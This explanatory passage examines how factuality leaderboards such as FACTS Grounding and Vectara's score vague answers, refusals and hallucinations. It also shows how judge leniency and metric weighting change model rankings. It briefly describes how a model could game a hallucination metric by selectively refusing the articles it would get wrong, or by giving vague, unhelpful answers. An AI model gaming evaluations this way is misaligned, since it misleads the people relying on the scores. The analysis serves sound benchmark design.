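1. **Eligibility.** Each judge compares the response with the user's request and with a baseline response, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. The response is ineligible only if all three judges report major issues.
2. **Grounding.** Each judge decides whether the prompt and its document support every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response.

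An ineligible response counts as inaccurate, however faithful it is. A model's final score is the average percentage of accurate responses across the three judges and the benchmark's public and private halves.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is ineligible. It is faithful to the document, but it doesn't help the user, who already knew that revenue had fallen. A summary of wind power's advantages and disadvantages is ineligible for the same reason, because its only content is that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

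A response has to pass both phases, so a system can't make up for failing one by doing well on the other. The coin-tossing system would gain nothing here, because its chatty replies would fail on grounding whenever they contained made-up claims, and averaging couldn't offset those failures.

For the nine models on the first leaderboard, the check made little difference. These are six of them:

| Model | Score before disqualification | Final score |
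|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1% to 5%, though the averages fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Only the top two models changed rank, swapping places. Their scores were within a point of each other in both rankings, with margins of error of almost two points, so the swap may be due to chance.

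Perhaps these models seldom gave evasive answers, since there was no particular reason for them to game a new benchmark. But the check is also very lenient. When the team compared each judge's eligibility verdicts with correct labels for 450 responses, the miss rates were 63% for Claude, 74% for Gemini and 81% for GPT-4o.

The paper doesn't define a miss, but it is probably an ineligible response that a judge accepted. Otherwise, the judges would have rejected most of the eligible responses, and the leaderboard scores would have dropped much further. If so, GPT-4o caught only 19% of the ineligible responses, and the panel could not have caught more than that because all three judges must agree to reject a response. The team chose unanimity to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on grounding.

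The eligibility judges are also unlikely to detect omissions, because they aren't given the document. The team tested them with and without it, and used the version without it because its verdicts matched the correct labels better overall. If a system told the museum visitor only that entry is free for under-18s, the judge would receive a direct answer to a question about ticket prices. The Monday closure would be missing from the judge's input unless the baseline response mentioned it.

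The grounding phase also makes errors. With the prompts the team selected, the judges accepted 32% to 56% of the responses that people had labeled as not fully grounded.

Google DeepMind (2025) released version 2 of the benchmark in December 2025 as part of a larger suite. This version keeps the tasks and the disqualification rule, but it replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revises the grounding prompt (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *The FACTS Leaderboard*, doesn't report scores before disqualification, so it is unclear whether the newer judges reject more responses.

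Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (62.1%). The paper's standings are a year old and include no models released in 2026. They also can't be compared with the version 1 scores, because a different panel graded each set.

### Reporting refusals and length separately

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, leaves unhelpful responses out of its leaderboard's main score and reports them in separate columns. Models on the leaderboard summarize more than 7,700 articles. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

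The prompt tells models to reply "I am unable to summarize this text" if the content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. The hallucination rate excludes these refusals and covers only the articles a model summarized. The leaderboard also shows the answer rate (the share of articles summarized) and the average length of the summaries. Vectara explains that a model could otherwise lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles.

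Vectara's launch charts included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

A 95% cutoff still leaves some room for gaming. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 8% of the articles, but it refuses 5% of all the articles, choosing only ones it would have got wrong. Its reported rate is then 3 out of 95, or 3.2%, which would beat the leader. No model can pick its refusals that well, but when the leaders are separated by a point or two, refusing even 5% of the articles could change the ranking.

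An earlier edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, as it stood in August 2025, handled refusals differently. The company gave each model 1,000 documents and calculated every hallucination rate from the 831 that all the models had summarized. No model could gain on its rivals by skipping a hard document, because that document then dropped out for everyone. The drawback is that the models that refused most often determined which documents counted, and some of their refusals occurred because harmless words in news articles had set off content filters.

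The length column helps readers spot summaries that say little, but length alone doesn't explain the differences in hallucination rate. In the August 2025 table, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words with a hallucination rate of 0.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 116 words with 4.5%. A longer summary has more chances for error, but if the two models had made errors at the same rate per word, Claude's figure would have been about 1.2%, so length accounts for only a small part of the gap. Short summaries can also have high hallucination rates. Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words and hallucinated in 18.3% of its summaries.

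A vague response passes more easily on Vectara's leaderboard than on FACTS. "The company faced challenges in Q3" would count as an answered article with no hallucination, and only the length column would suggest a problem. But the leaderboard also reports how often a model refuses, which a single combined score wouldn't show.

### Four responses, three remedies

No experiment has run all three remedies on the same responses. The museum example gives an idea of how they should differ:

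| Response to the visitor | Harmonic mean of attribution and specificity | Precision and coverage | Eligibility, then grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence, copied word for word | Low, because it fits the conversation badly | Full marks | Probably passes, since the answer is in there |
| "The museum was founded in 1902." | Low, for the same reason | No coverage | Fails on eligibility, if the judges are strict enough |
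| "Entry is free for under-18s." | Probably high | Covers one fact of two | Probably passes |
| The invented price | Low, because the evidence contradicts it | Zero on both | Eligible, but fails on grounding |

Developers with the resources should use both the specificity score, the only measure that detects the copied sentence, and coverage, the only one that detects the missing closure. They should add an eligibility check for documents that have no list of facts. The main obstacle is the extra work and computation. An average needs only the two existing scores, but an eligibility check needs extra calls to a judge model, and coverage needs someone to decide which facts matter.

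### Who sets the weights

Any combined score also depends on a judgment about how much one quality is worth compared with another. The harmonic mean can include this openly, with a weight *w* for attribution and 1 − *w* for specificity:

*H* = 1 / (*w*/*A* + (1 − *w*)/*S*)

With Chawla's automatic scores, T5 beats ControlCodes as long as *w* is below about 0.66, so ControlCodes is the better choice for a developer who considers attribution more than about 1.9 times as important as specificity. This is the same 1.9 as before, because doubling every specificity score has the same effect on the ranking as doubling specificity's weight relative to attribution's. An evaluator who picks a scale therefore also picks the weights, perhaps without noticing.

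The ordinary F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the user. In Santillana's Portuguese test, Claude's average answer contained about 9.5 supported claims and 2.2 unsupported ones, while Grok's contained 3.8 and 0.5. Claude therefore gave 5.7 more supported claims and 1.7 more unsupported ones, so it is the better choice only if one unsupported claim does less harm than about 3.4 supported claims do good. That is probably true for a fan who wants to know why a driver lost the race, but probably not for a nurse checking a dose.

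Refusals require a similar judgment. Another part of the FACTS suite asks models factual questions without giving them a source. Cheng and colleagues found that o3 answered 57.0% correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. o3 is more accurate, but it also failed on about 41% of the questions without declining them, compared with 31% for GPT-5. GPT-5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about an eighth as much harm as a right answer does good.

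The publisher of a public leaderboard makes these decisions for its readers. Google counts an evasive response as being as bad as a false one, and its suite's overall score is the plain average of four tests. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first on that average but fourth on grounding, so a company that only wants answers from its own manuals should ignore the average. Google's models lead both rankings. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for journalists, recommends treating the specific rankings with caution and suggests that researchers without ties to any AI company replicate them.

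Chawla and colleagues think people may have to decide case by case which score matters more. Publishers can help by reporting the separate scores along with the combined one, so readers can apply their own weights. Developers should write down their weights before they see any results, because with a free choice of mean and scale, they could have declared either T5 or ControlCodes the winner.
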